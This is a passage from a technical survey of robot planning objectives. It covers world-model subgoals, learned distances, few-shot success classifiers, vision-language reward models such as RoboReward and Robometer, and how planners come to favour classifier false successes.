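Subgoals avoid the long distances that embeddings measure badly. Alrasheed and colleagues define a model's plannable range as the largest target distance at which it still ranks plans reliably. Prediction errors are another reason to keep targets within this range. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on planning error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

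The difficulty in using subgoals is finding them. LeWM's short-range success rate on PushT is 94.5%. If the planner had perfect subgoals every 25 steps, and each stretch succeeded independently at that rate, it would solve 0.945³, or about 84%, of problems that start 75 steps from the goal.

Points on a straight line between the start and goal embeddings don't work as subgoals. If the embeddings of real states form a horseshoe with the start and goal at its ends, the midpoint of the line lies in the gap, where no real state exists. The nearest real states are the start and the goal, so a planner aiming at the midpoint would stay put. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) tried this kind of interpolation with LeWM in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*. Their network recovered actions almost perfectly from real pairs of successive embeddings (R² = 0.993), but planning along the line went badly.

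FF-JEPA, a system by Masip and colleagues, learns subgoals from successful demonstrations. A second network receives the current embedding and predicts the embedding 25 steps later. CEM then searches for actions that reach the predicted embedding, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tried both a network that outputs a single prediction and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into one of several plausible predictions.

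| PushT problem | LeWM with goal image | FF-JEPA, single prediction | FF-JEPA, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 25 steps of a demonstration | 94.5% | 77.0% | 96.1% |
| Last 75 steps | 3.5% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Random start | 0.0% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

All three planners had the same step limits but different information. FF-JEPA receives no goal image because it learned the block's fixed final position from the demonstrations, so it can't pursue a different goal without new ones. But it needs few demonstrations, and with 200 carefully selected ones instead of 8,318, it still solved 76.2% of problems from random starts.

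Success levelled off after about 250 steps, so more time didn't fix the remaining failures. Masip and colleagues saw some subgoals of poor quality and some that didn't include the pusher. In other failures, the subgoal looked correct but showed the pusher far from its current position, and the agent drifted away.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal image. Its system, ID-WM, uses a diffusion model to turn the current state and a list of random numbers into a state reachable within a fixed number of steps. The planner can chain these jumps to consider a distant route without choosing any actions. It runs CEM over the random numbers to find a chain that ends near the goal embedding. A second search, with an ordinary world model, then finds the actions for each jump.

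The upper search can find wormholes too, because unusual random numbers may produce a jump that no actions can carry out. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each number z_i whose size exceeds a threshold τ:

average over i of max(0, |z_i| − τ)^p

With τ = 2 and p = 2, the penalty is 0 for a value of 1.5 and 9 for a value of 5. The penalty keeps the search close to values seen in training, but it doesn't ensure that the robot can get from one subgoal to the next. The robot works through the whole chain of subgoals before it plans a new chain, so if it misses the first subgoal, the next may be out of reach.

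Across Wall, PushT and several mazes, Zhou and colleagues report relative improvements of 135% over a single-level world model and 38.5% over the other methods they tried, including learned policies and diffusion planners. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a related system using the V-JEPA 2 robot model picked up and placed objects in 70% of real trials from a single goal image, compared with 0% without the hierarchy. The earlier V-JEPA 2 results for this task needed three images chosen by a person.

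*H-JEPA* (2026) gives its upper level a separate embedding that retains features that change slowly. Its gains come partly from shorter subproblems and partly from measuring progress in that coarser embedding, so the benefits of hierarchy don't always come from subgoals alone.

### Is the embedding wrong, or the way the planner reads it?

Singh argues that when a model predicts well but plans badly, the problem can be the distance the planner uses to compare embeddings, rather than the model itself. Yu (2026) supports this view in *Time-to-Goal*. With LeWM's encoder and predictor frozen, a learned distance raised average success on four navigation and manipulation benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0%, which is close to or above the results of H-JEPA's hierarchical planners. *Predictive but Not Plannable* gives the most direct statement of the opposing view, that planning needs embeddings whose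 distances already reflect what the agent can reach.

The fairest comparison across studies uses goals 25 steps away and a limit of 50 steps. The table compares the neighbourhood graph cost of You and colleagues, applied to an ordinary LeWM, with Euclidean distance in CTWM's retrained encoder. Each entry starts from that study's own LeWM result.

| Task | Same encoder, graph cost | Retrained encoder, Euclidean distance |
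|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91.4% → 99.8% | 88.8% → 100% |
| Reacher | 99.6% → 99.4% | 83.3% → 82.3% |
| PushT | 90.6% → 91.2% | 91.5% → 92.2% |
| Cube | 47.6% → 57.9% | 64.8% → 89.8% |

The two remedies do equally well on TwoRoom, and neither matters on Reacher or PushT. Retraining does better only on Cube, where the test problems differ because You and colleagues removed those that start out solved. Removing them lowers the percentages You and colleagues report but doesn't explain why CTWM gained 25 points and the graph 10. A more likely explanation is that LeWM's embeddings do a poor job of separating what matters on Cube. In tests by Min and colleagues, Euclidean distance couldn't rank Cube outcomes even when it was computed from the embeddings of the real final images.

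For goals 100 steps away, the two methods were tested with different step limits. On TwoRoom, Singh's learned cost solved 92% of problems with a limit of 50 steps and 98% with 150, while CTWM solved 98.3% with 125. These results don't favor either method. On PushT, again with different limits, the graph cost solved 27.9% and CTWM 26.5%, so both methods failed on most of the distant pushing problems.

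A decisive experiment would train an ordinary and a reshaped encoder on the same data, then plan with both a plain and a learned distance on each. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* reports three of the four combinations on TwoRoom: with Euclidean distance, the ordinary encoder (LeWM) scores 97.4% and the reshaped encoder 99.0%, and with the learned distance, the reshaped encoder scores 100%. It omits the combination that Singh's side recommends, a learned distance on the ordinary encoder. Goals 25 steps away are also too easy to reach on this task for the results to distinguish the methods.

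### Choosing what to change

The evidence doesn't support one remedy for every failure, but it does suggest an order in which to try them.

1. **Change the cost** if a simple readout recovers the quantities that decide success within their tolerance, and the predictions hold up. TwoRoom is the clearest case. This is also the cheapest change.
2. **Retrain the encoder** if the readout misses the tolerance, or if the cost misranks real outcomes close to the goal. When the success criterion is known and the data contain its quantities, supervise all of them. Otherwise, CTWM has the best results so far among methods that need no task labels.
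3. **Change the target** if the planner succeeds at short range and still fails at long range with a better cost. Learned subgoals like FF-JEPA's suit one fixed task with good demonstrations. If the goal changes from one request to the next, the planner needs a system like ID-WM that still accepts a goal image.

If prediction is the weak part, as in many of the Wall failures that RC-aux corrected, training on longer predictions should come before any of these. For tasks with contact, Euclidean distance should still be compared after retraining, since on PushT it beat a learned distance that tracked time better. The readout test is only a guide. Hara and Suzuki found that a frozen V-JEPA 2 gave a more accurate readout after their training but a lower success rate, so the final choice has to be based on task success.

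## Training a success classifier from examples

A success classifier gives each predicted picture o a probability of success, p = f(o), and the planner searches for actions that lead to a high p. This can avoid two problems with scoring pictures by the number of steps left to reach a goal image. Under that score, a lid one push short of closed is almost as good as a closed one, and the arm's pose in the goal image counts as part of the task.

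A classifier learns which pictures count as alike from labelled examples, whereas a distance uses a formula. If people label pictures of a fork to the right of a plate as successes, with the plate in different places and the arm in different positions, the network can learn to accept all of them. It can also learn to reject a fork on the rim of the plate, although that picture closely resembles a success. The user doesn't have to pick one acceptable arrangement in advance, so the planner can aim for whichever is easiest to reach. The video model's task is also simpler than with marked points, because it only has to produce pictures, not track individual pixels.

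Labels are hard to get because an image classifier trained from scratch needs many pictures of success and failure for every new task. Xie and colleagues point out that collecting failures takes time and feels unnatural to most users. Their 2018 method, few-shot goal inference, takes the failures from other tasks, so the user supplies only a few successes.

### Learning a new goal from five pictures

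To prepare the classifier, Xie and colleagues photographed random pairs of objects in many relative positions. Each task was one relation, such as "the first object is to the left of the second". They assembled 122 tasks, each with about 25 pictures of success and 45 of failure. They included more failures because there are more ways to fail. Some pictures were used for several tasks, so the whole set contained only 5,490 pictures. The arm was in a random position in every picture, and about a third of the pictures also contained irrelevant objects.

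They then looked for network parameters θ that adapt quickly to a new task. This is called meta-training, and one round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the earlier tasks and draw five of its successes, o₁ to o₅.
2. Adjust the parameters with a gradient step that makes the network more confident about these five pictures:

   θ′ = θ − α × ∇ Σ over n of −log f(oₙ; θ)

3. Test the adjusted classifier on other pictures from the same task, including failures.
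4. Change the starting parameters θ so that this test would have gone better.

The starting parameters are therefore judged by how well the classifier works after it is given five examples of success. For a new task, the user supplies five pictures and the system repeats only step 2.

A much simpler classifier shows how successes alone can be enough. Suppose two numbers describe each picture. The first, r, is 1 if the fork is to the right of the plate, 0 if it is on the plate and −1 if it is to the left. The second, q, is the arm's position. The classifier computes a score called a logit and turns it into a probability:

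logit = b + w_r × r + w_q × q

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Suppose meta-training has set b to −2.5 and both weights to 0, so every picture starts with a success probability of 0.08. The user's five pictures all have r = 1, and their arm positions average 0. One step with α = 1 adds 4.62 to both b and w_r and leaves w_q at 0.

| Outcome | Logit after the step | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
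| Fork to the right of the plate | 6.7 | 0.999 |
| Fork on the plate | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Fork to the left of the plate | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The arm doesn't affect the classifier's output because its positions in the five successes cancelled out. With a single picture in which q is 0.9, the same step would have given the arm a weight of 0.83 and the fork a weight of 0.92. The result also depends on the starting value of b. If b had started at 0, the fork on the left would have ended with a probability of 0.5, so the five successes wouldn't have been enough to reject it. A real network works from pixels and has many more parameters, and meta-training can also teach it to ignore the arm altogether.

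### Scoring predictions and chaining tasks

During planning, the adapted classifier scores the frames that the video model predicts. Xie and colleagues found that its probabilities weren't always well calibrated, meaning that outcomes scored at 0.9 might succeed less than nine times out of ten. They therefore gave credit only for confident successes:

reward = p if p is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise

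They chose the threshold τ by testing different values on a separate set of tasks. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 would remove the false success with the fork on the plate. But a threshold that is too high also rejects real successes, and no threshold helps with a failure that the classifier scores at 0.999.

For a compound task, such as setting a table, the user provides a few pictures for each part. The system builds one classifier per part and plans with the first until it indicates success, then switches to the second. This way, no single classifier has to assess the whole table. However, if the first classifier indicates success wrongly, the robot moves on too early. After the switch, the objective no longer covers the first part, so the robot could disturb that arrangement while working on the second.

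### The 2018 tests

Xie and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with 20 arrangement tasks and ten pairs of objects, none of which had appeared in meta-training. The planner used a video prediction model. According to Ebert and colleagues, a task in this experiment counted as solved if more than half of one object was correctly positioned relative to the other.

Planning with the classifier succeeded far more often than planning with pixel distance or with distance in the embedding of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Both distances were measured to the nearest of the same five example pictures. They did badly because the planner mostly moved the arm to its pose in an example picture and ignored the objects, as plots of the planning costs show.

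The researchers also sorted the failures by cause, attributing a failure to the classifier if it accepted a final picture that wasn't a success or rejected a plan that would have worked. They attributed the rest to the planner, for instance when a plan succeeded in the predicted video but not in reality. About half of the failures on single tasks came from the planner or the video model, and Xie and colleagues estimate that the planner could have solved at least 85% of these tasks with a suitable objective. Together, these figures imply a success rate of roughly 70% with the classifier. Unfamiliar irrelevant objects were the most common cause of failure, although a third of the training pictures had contained irrelevant objects.

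Two further tests used the classifier to train policies in simulation, without planning on predicted images. In the first, a gripper had to arrange a rope of pearls into a given shape, anywhere on the table and in any colour. Meta-training used 360 shapes, and the test used 30 others. The error is the average distance between corresponding pearls in the achieved and target shapes, after aligning their centres. In the second, an agent had to find a particular object in a three-dimensional game environment. A person judged 45 trials, five for each of nine tasks.

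| Objective | Rope: median error | Navigation: success |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot classifier | 0.27 | 77.8% |
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 44.0% |
| True state of the rope | 0.16 | not tested |

The classifier halved the rope error compared with pixel distance, even though the simulated images were clean and had a fixed background, which should suit pixel distance. The navigation result is weaker evidence that the classifier can handle new goals, because the target objects had appeared in meta-training, though in different combinations.

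In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the optimiser found a rope shape that the classifier wrongly accepted. A better search would therefore not have helped with these tasks, and might have found more such shapes.

### No direction far from success

A classifier can judge finished scenes well and still be a poor objective for planning. Suppose the fork is 40 cm from the right side of the plate, and the planner can move it at most 15 cm within its horizon. Every candidate plan fails, so thresholding the classifier's output gives them all a reward of 0, even those that move the fork toward the plate.

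Removing the threshold helps only if the classifier ranks failures by how close they are to success. A fork 5 cm from success and one 40 cm away get the same training label, so the classifier may output 0.02 for the nearer fork and 0.03 for the farther one. Using the logit instead of the probability enlarges small differences but doesn't change the ranking, which is all CEM uses. By contrast, the expected distance between a marked point and its goal still falls as the object gets nearer.

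One remedy is to add a distance to the classifier. In the desk tasks of their VP² benchmark, Tian and colleagues found that planning worked better with both pixel error and a classifier than with pixel error alone. Written so that confidence in success lowers the cost, their formula is

C = 0.5 × pixel error − 10 × logit

added up over the predicted frames. Each task has its own classifier, trained on 2,500 simulated recordings. The simulator's reward for each frame supplied the labels, so nobody had to label pictures, but the method can't be copied directly to a real desk.

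When the two terms rank plans differently, their weights determine which plan the robot chooses. In the earlier example of pixel error, a plan that delivered the object but left the arm in the wrong place had an error of 200, and a plan that matched only the arm had an error of 20. Suppose the classifier gives the first plan a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01, which correspond to logits of 4.6 and −4.6.

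| Weight of the logit | Object delivered, arm elsewhere | Object untouched, arm matched | Planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 − 4.6 = 95.4 | 10 + 4.6 = 14.6 | The untouched object |
| 10 | 100 − 46 = 54 | 10 + 46 = 56 | The delivered object |

Tian and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10,000 and found that 10 worked best. They tuned the weight using the simulator instead of the video model, so the best weight for predicted frames may be different. The sum also has the faults of whichever distance it includes, so a marked point or a learned step count would be a better choice than pixel error where the task allows one.

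### Predicting whether success lies ahead

Another remedy is to change what the classifier predicts. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, train a network to estimate whether the task will be solved in the future, using pictures or other records of success and recordings of the agent's actions. The network C is trained to output 1 for the success examples. For every other recorded step, the label comes from its own estimate for the next step:

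C / (1 − C) at this step = γ × C / (1 − C) at the next step

The ratio C / (1 − C), where C is the classifier's output, represents the probability of future success, with later successes counting less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the ratio is 0.5 at some state, it should be 0.45 one step earlier and 0.17 ten steps earlier. The output therefore rises as the agent approaches success. It indicates progress, like the shortest-path distances learned by dynamic programming, but toward a set of successful states instead of one goal image.

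Eysenbach and colleagues used the network to train policies, which learned to pick up a hammer and knock a nail into a board. None of the methods they compared it with, most of which first learn a separate reward function, could do this. Eysenbach and colleagues didn't use the network as a planning cost for predicted pictures. Their method also needs recordings with actions for the new task, whereas few-shot goal inference needs only five photographs.

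Their paper identifies an ambiguity that affects any method based on successes alone. A person who tidies a room might supply pictures of objects mostly on eye-level shelves, because those are convenient. A robot that usually works near the floor could learn that high shelves are a better result than low ones, although the person would have been happy with either. The examples show how often each kind of success occurred, but not how often the person tried for it. The researchers therefore also derive a version that prepares for the worst case across the person's possible habits.

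### RoboReward

The classifiers above need examples for each new task. By 2026, researchers were training general reward models that instead take a sentence describing the task. These models start from vision-language models, networks trained on large collections of images and text.

In *RoboReward* (2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues present two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each takes an instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and outputs a score for the final state:

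| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | A small change in the right direction, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing |
| 4 | The right place and intention, but one minor requirement is missing |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

The five levels are a compromise between a yes-or-no classifier and a continuous measure of progress. In simulated tests, policies learned faster from predicted progress than from yes-or-no predictions. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can label them more consistently.

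Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create failures from existing videos, which they did in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and failure if it is to clean the pot. Second, they cut successful videos short. Another vision-language model checked the resulting labels. The training set has 45,072 examples, including real failures, which people had scored while evaluating robot policies.

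Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 examples with human-checked labels. Their own models hadn't seen the instructions in these examples during training. They measured each model's mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the predicted and correct scores.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
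| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, although it barely changed on the subset of real policy evaluations. Accuracy also varied widely between robots. The 8B model's error was 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot, about twice its average.

A mean absolute error of 0.665 doesn't show how often the model reports a false success. A model that confused scores 1 and 2 would do little harm, because both mean failure. A model that confused 4 and 5 just as often would have the same mean absolute error but would accept unfinished tasks.

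Lee and colleagues also used the 8B model's scores to train policies on a real arm. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person judged each attempt. Success at picking up a toy monkey and putting it on a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with human judgements. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The scores were therefore accurate enough to be useful, but worse than human judgement on the second task.

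### Robometer

RoboReward scores an attempt when it has ended. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, describe a model with 4 billion parameters that can also score every frame along the way. It has three outputs:

- progress, a number from 0 to 1 for each frame
- the probability of success for each frame
- a preference, when it receives two videos, for the one that does the task better

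The model is trained on preferences between videos so that it can learn from failures. In a successful demonstration, it's reasonable to assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. In a failed attempt, the robot might lift a cup, drop it and pick it up again, and nobody has recorded how much progress each frame represents. But we can still say that a successful video is better than a failed one without any further labelling.

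Liang and colleagues train their model on RBM-1M, a dataset of more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures. They compare successes with failures, videos of one task with videos of another, and ordinary videos with versions in which part of the action runs backwards. Every video in these comparisons has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

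The success output depends on knowing when each task was finished. Many recordings continue after that because the person controlling the robot was slow to stop, so the researchers looked at ten recordings from each source and set a typical end point. Where the end points varied too much, they used the recordings only for comparisons.

The model was tested on new recordings from three institutions to see how well its final progress scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

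| Model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer, trained on RBM-1M | 0.64 |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.66. Without ties, 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order. RoboReward's whole-number scores can easily tie, which lowers its result on this measure.

A further test shows why a model needs failures to learn what success is. When Robometer was trained only on progress labels from successful videos, its scores rose closely in line with time in other successful videos (correlation 0.93), but its τ was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised τ to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64, while the correlation with time hardly changed. A model can apparently do well on successful videos by recognising what usually comes next, without detecting whether the task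 has succeeded.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether Robometer could detect failures in 100 attempts by a real arm, 70 of which had failed. They treated sudden drops or stalls in the progress score as signs of failure. Robometer's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, against 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. On folding a towel it was only 0.58. Training on examples from the intended setting raised τ from 0.44 to 0.80 on a separate collection of robot failures and corrections.

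Robometer can also work through a compound task in stages, as Xie and colleagues did in 2018. A vision-language model splits the instruction into stages, and Robometer's success output determines when the robot moves to the next one. Like any camera-based objective, Robometer can't detect whether a grasp is firm until something visibly slips. It also receives only a few frames of a long video, so it can miss an event that matters later, and it hasn't learned to recognise dangerous states.

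### Using these models in a planner

Both reward models were built for videos of real attempts. A planner would give them predicted videos, which may be blurred or show impossible events, and the accuracy figures above don't cover that case. LeWM and other latent planners don't produce images, so they would need either a decoder that turns embeddings into images or a classifier trained on the embeddings.

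Computation is another obstacle, as it was for the large vision-language scorer that Barbeau and colleagues judged too slow for planning. A planner could reduce computation by searching with a fast distance and using the reward model to score only the few best plans, but any good plan discarded during the search would never reach the reward model.

### Choosing between points, distances and classifiers

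Ebert and colleagues compare the main types of objective by how much work each requires from the user and which tasks it can express. The comparison below adds later methods.

| Objective | What the user supplies | What it can express | Guidance far from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked points | A few clicks | Particular objects at particular places | Good, unless the route needs a detour |
| Pixel distance | A picture of the finished scene | That scene, including the arm | None once the object doesn't overlap its goal position |
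| Embedding distance | The same picture | That scene, without details the encoder drops | Often flat or misleading |
| Learned step count | The same picture | That scene, including the arm | Good where the recordings cover the route |
| Few-shot classifier | About five pictures of success | Relations, alternatives and ranges of arrangements | Little |
| General reward model | A sentence | Many tasks whose result is visible | Some, if its progress score is accurate for this robot |

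The second column doesn't include the one-time setup before anyone uses the system. For a few-shot classifier, someone has to label pictures of many related tasks, and would probably have to do this again to switch from arranging objects to folding cloth.

Marked points are the best choice for moving a cup to a particular spot, because they are quick to set and precise. A classifier is worth the effort of providing five example pictures when the goal is to put the cup in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. No experiment has compared the two directly on the same tasks, because Ebert and colleagues considered them too different for a fair test.

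When the robot starts far from success, it can plan with a distance first and then with the classifier. A distance based on a marked point or a step count can bring the cup close to the plate, and the classifier can then take over and determine when the robot should stop. The robot has to switch before the distance starts to favour one exact position, or it will use its last steps to match details that don't affect the classifier's output.

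## False successes under optimisation and how to reduce them

A classifier that does well on a test set can still lead a robot to failures, because the planner tries hundreds of plans and acts on those with the best scores, which can include failures that the classifier overrates.

Suppose a planner considers 300 plans for a hard task, and only one would succeed. The classifier accepts 90% of successes and 2% of failures, so it is right 94% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both. Among the 300 plans, it accepts on average 0.9 successes and 299 × 0.02 ≈ 6 failures, so only about 13% of the plans it accepts would succeed.

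The share of accepted plans that actually succeed depends heavily on how rare success is. If 30 of the 300 plans would succeed, the classifier accepts 27 of them and about 5 failures, so 83% of the accepted plans succeed. If only one plan would succeed, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.3% for half of the accepted plans to succeed. A small test set can't confirm such a low rate, since 1,000 test failures would include only about three false successes.

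The search then samples around the accepted plans. Suppose the next 300 candidates are spread evenly around them, and each has the same outcome as the accepted plan it is near. About 39 would succeed and 261 would fail. If the classifier made its errors at random, it would accept 35 of the successes and only 5 of the failures, so a second round would remove most of the false successes. But a network usually gives similar pictures similar scores. If it also accepts 90% of the plans near a false success, 235 failures pass along with the 35 successes, and the share of accepted plans that succeed stays at 13%. More rounds of search don't correct an error that neighbouring plans share. This fits the rope test of Xie and colleagues, where the optimiser converged on shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted.

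### Where false successes come from

One source of false successes is predicted images that differ from the training set. A classifier trained on photographs of cups may misclassify a predicted frame in which the cup is smeared across the gripper. The search tries many unusual actions, which produce many odd frames, and keeps the actions whose frames happen to score well. Learned distances have the same weakness when a planner applies them to predicted embeddings.

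A wrong prediction can also cause a false success, even when the classifier makes no mistake. For example, the predicted frame may show an open drawer, which the classifier correctly accepts, but the real gripper slips off the handle. Training the classifier on better-labelled real photographs won't fix this, because the predicted frame does show success.

Finally, a failure can have the same visible features as a success. If every open drawer in the training pictures was the requested one, the classifier may have learned to accept any open drawer. If so, it will accept the wrong drawer even when the prediction is perfect and the picture is sharp and ordinary.

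To help tell these cases apart after a failed attempt, a person looks at the predicted final frame and the classifier scores the real one.

| Does the predicted frame show the task done? | Does the classifier accept the real final frame? | Likely source of the false success |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The predicted picture was unlike the training set |
| Yes | No | The prediction was wrong |
| No | Yes | The failure shares the visible marks of success |

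This distinction affects whether the robot tries again when it replans. If the gripper slipped, the next camera picture shows a closed drawer, so the robot can try again, though it may repeat the mistake if the predictor still predicts that the same grasp will work. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the classifier also accepts the new picture, so the robot stops.

### A planning case with two sources of error

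In *iVideoGPT*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the first two kinds of false success, unfamiliar pictures and wrong predictions, when they tested their video model on the VP² benchmark. On the slide-opening task, planning with iVideoGPT succeeded in 16% of trials on average, compared with 57% for the older video model SVG′ and 72% for the simulator. Yet iVideoGPT had scored very well on the usual measures of video quality for this task.

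The slide opens only if the gripper has caught its handle. In images of 64 by 64 pixels, even people find it hard to see whether it has. In a few recordings, iVideoGPT predicted that the slide would open although the robot's movement was too imprecise to open it. Such errors hardly affect an average over a validation set, but a planner that samples many actions and picks the best will tend to find them. iVideoGPT reduces each predicted frame to 16 discrete codes, and Wu and colleagues suspect that this compression makes the problem worse. They expect higher resolution to help but didn't test it.

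Wu and colleagues also found that the benchmark's success classifier gave high scores to some low-quality predictions and to movements that were unlikely to open the slide. The simulator removes both this problem and inaccurate prediction, because its frames are correct and look like the classifier's training pictures. The 56-percentage-point gap between iVideoGPT and the simulator therefore doesn't show how much each problem contributed, and they give examples of both but no counts. Even with the simulator, 28% of trials failed, so some failures had other causes, such as the search or the rest of the planning cost.

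### Treating visited states as failures

Most research on reducing false successes concerns reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves its policy by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The classifier's output is the reward, so the policy learns to reach whatever the classifier accepts.

A fixed classifier is never trained on the pictures it mistakes for successes. VICE (variational inverse control with events) keeps training the classifier while the robot learns, as Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. It labels the user's pictures as successes and every state the robot visits as a failure. If the robot finds a false success, it returns there often, so that state appears often among the failures and its score drops.

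The cost of this rule is that the robot also visits real successes. For an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of picture, the ideal output for a state is

p = a / (a + b)

where a is the state's share of the success examples and b its share of the visited states. (VICE's own formula also includes the probability of the robot's action.) Suppose the task is to put a mug on a coaster.

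| State | Share of success examples | Share of visited states | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug beside the coaster, a false success | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Mug on the coaster, early in training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Mug on the coaster, late in training | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Mug on the coaster with its handle turned left, late in training | 1% | 10% | 0.09 |

The rule removes the false success, but it also lowers the score of the real success as the robot gets better. In the last row, the classifier almost rejects a good outcome because the robot reaches it more often than the user photographed it.

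Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured the harm from such mislabelled successes in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. In that kind of learning, a network is trained to tell an agent's recordings from an expert's, and the agent earns reward when its recordings pass for the expert's. The agents followed instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in a simulated grid world. Removing their successful recordings from the examples labelled as failures cut the data they needed to learn to a tenth or less. The researchers didn't test VICE, but it labels the agent's successes in the same way.

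To remove these recordings, they used the simulator's own success signal, which a real robot doesn't have. As a practical substitute, they paired a recording with a wrong instruction, which almost always makes it a failure. RoboReward later used the same idea in its training data. Because an agent could exploit gaps in this training, Żołna and colleagues added a second network that checks whether the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's.

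According to Singh and colleagues, VICE also usually needed about 50,000 success pictures and millions of practice steps to learn from images.

### Asking a person about the best-looking states

Singh and colleagues shortened the robot's practice by training VICE and the policy on all its stored experience instead of only its latest attempts. To get by with fewer examples, they had the robot show the user, at regular intervals, the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last question and ask whether the task was done. Pictures the user confirms join the success examples, and the rest join the failures unless VICE is also running and has already put them there.

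Asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, a common choice in machine learning, worked less well. Wrong labels do the most damage on high-scoring states, because a policy is optimised to reach those states rather than uncertain ones.

The researchers tested four methods on a real arm, giving each method 80 success pictures per task. The robot made 25 queries while learning to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 while learning to drape a cloth over a box and 75 while learning to put a book into a shelf, which were at most 0.4% of the steps it took. Training took 90 minutes to four hours, and each success rate below comes from ten trials.

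| Task | Questions and VICE | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelve a book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed at all three tasks, and only the combination of VICE and people's answers learned them all. The answers supply new kinds of success, which partly makes up for the successes that VICE mislabels, while VICE uses all the visited states that people don't have time to label. In the shelf task, the robot usually chose the nearest of several empty slots, which a single goal image wouldn't have allowed.

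Someone has to be present to answer, and Singh and colleagues themselves consider about 50 questions per training run a notable burden. If a planner shows the user only predicted frames, a convincing but wrong prediction gets a "yes". The robot therefore has to carry out the highest-scoring plan first so that the user can judge the real result.

### Near-misses and stricter thresholds

People can also collect misleading failures before training starts. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot on four insertion tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot. They made a separate classifier for each task from about 1,500 pictures of success and 3,000 of failure. They deliberately included near-misses among the failures, such as a module that was partly inserted, tilted or touching the wrong slot. The robot earned a reward only when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85.

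The finished policies succeeded in 98 to 100% of trials. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the near-misses with reducing false positives, but they report no comparison with training that left the near-misses out, and an operator also corrected the robot during training. The method works only for near-misses that people think of in advance, and someone must produce new ones for every task.

A stricter threshold accepts fewer false successes but also fewer real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) tested which error does more harm. In a simulated reaching task, they randomly relabelled some failures as successes in one set of runs, and some successes as failures in another. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes were labelled as failures, but its performance dropped sharply as more failures were labelled as successes.

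False successes are more harmful than missed ones because they give the robot a failure to aim for, whereas a missed success still leaves it other successes to pursue. But the errors in this test were random. A classifier that always accepts the same failure could do more harm, because the robot can return to that failure every time.

Lin and colleagues used the strictest possible reward, which accepts only an exact match with the goal image. This rules out false successes as long as the image shows everything that matters, so it wouldn't help with the orange in the closed box. Exact matches almost never happen in practice, so the method creates them during training by treating an image the robot has reached as the goal. In simulated tests, including one with a rope, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

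Ignoring the other successful states can make the robot slower. If the robot can get from any successful state to any other in at most d steps, the ideal policy under this reward takes at most d steps more than the quickest route to success.

A planner can raise the classifier's threshold, though not as far as requiring an exact match, which none of its candidates would meet. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers detection in the 300-candidate example from 90% to 50%, and false positives from 2% to 0.1%. The classifier then accepts 0.5 successes and 0.3 failures on average, so 63% of accepted plans are real successes instead of 13%. However, in 37% of searches it accepts nothing in the first round, and the planner needs another objective to rank its candidates.

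### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the reward model Robometer to study failures that share visible features with successes. In their task, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer opens at least 54 mm. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

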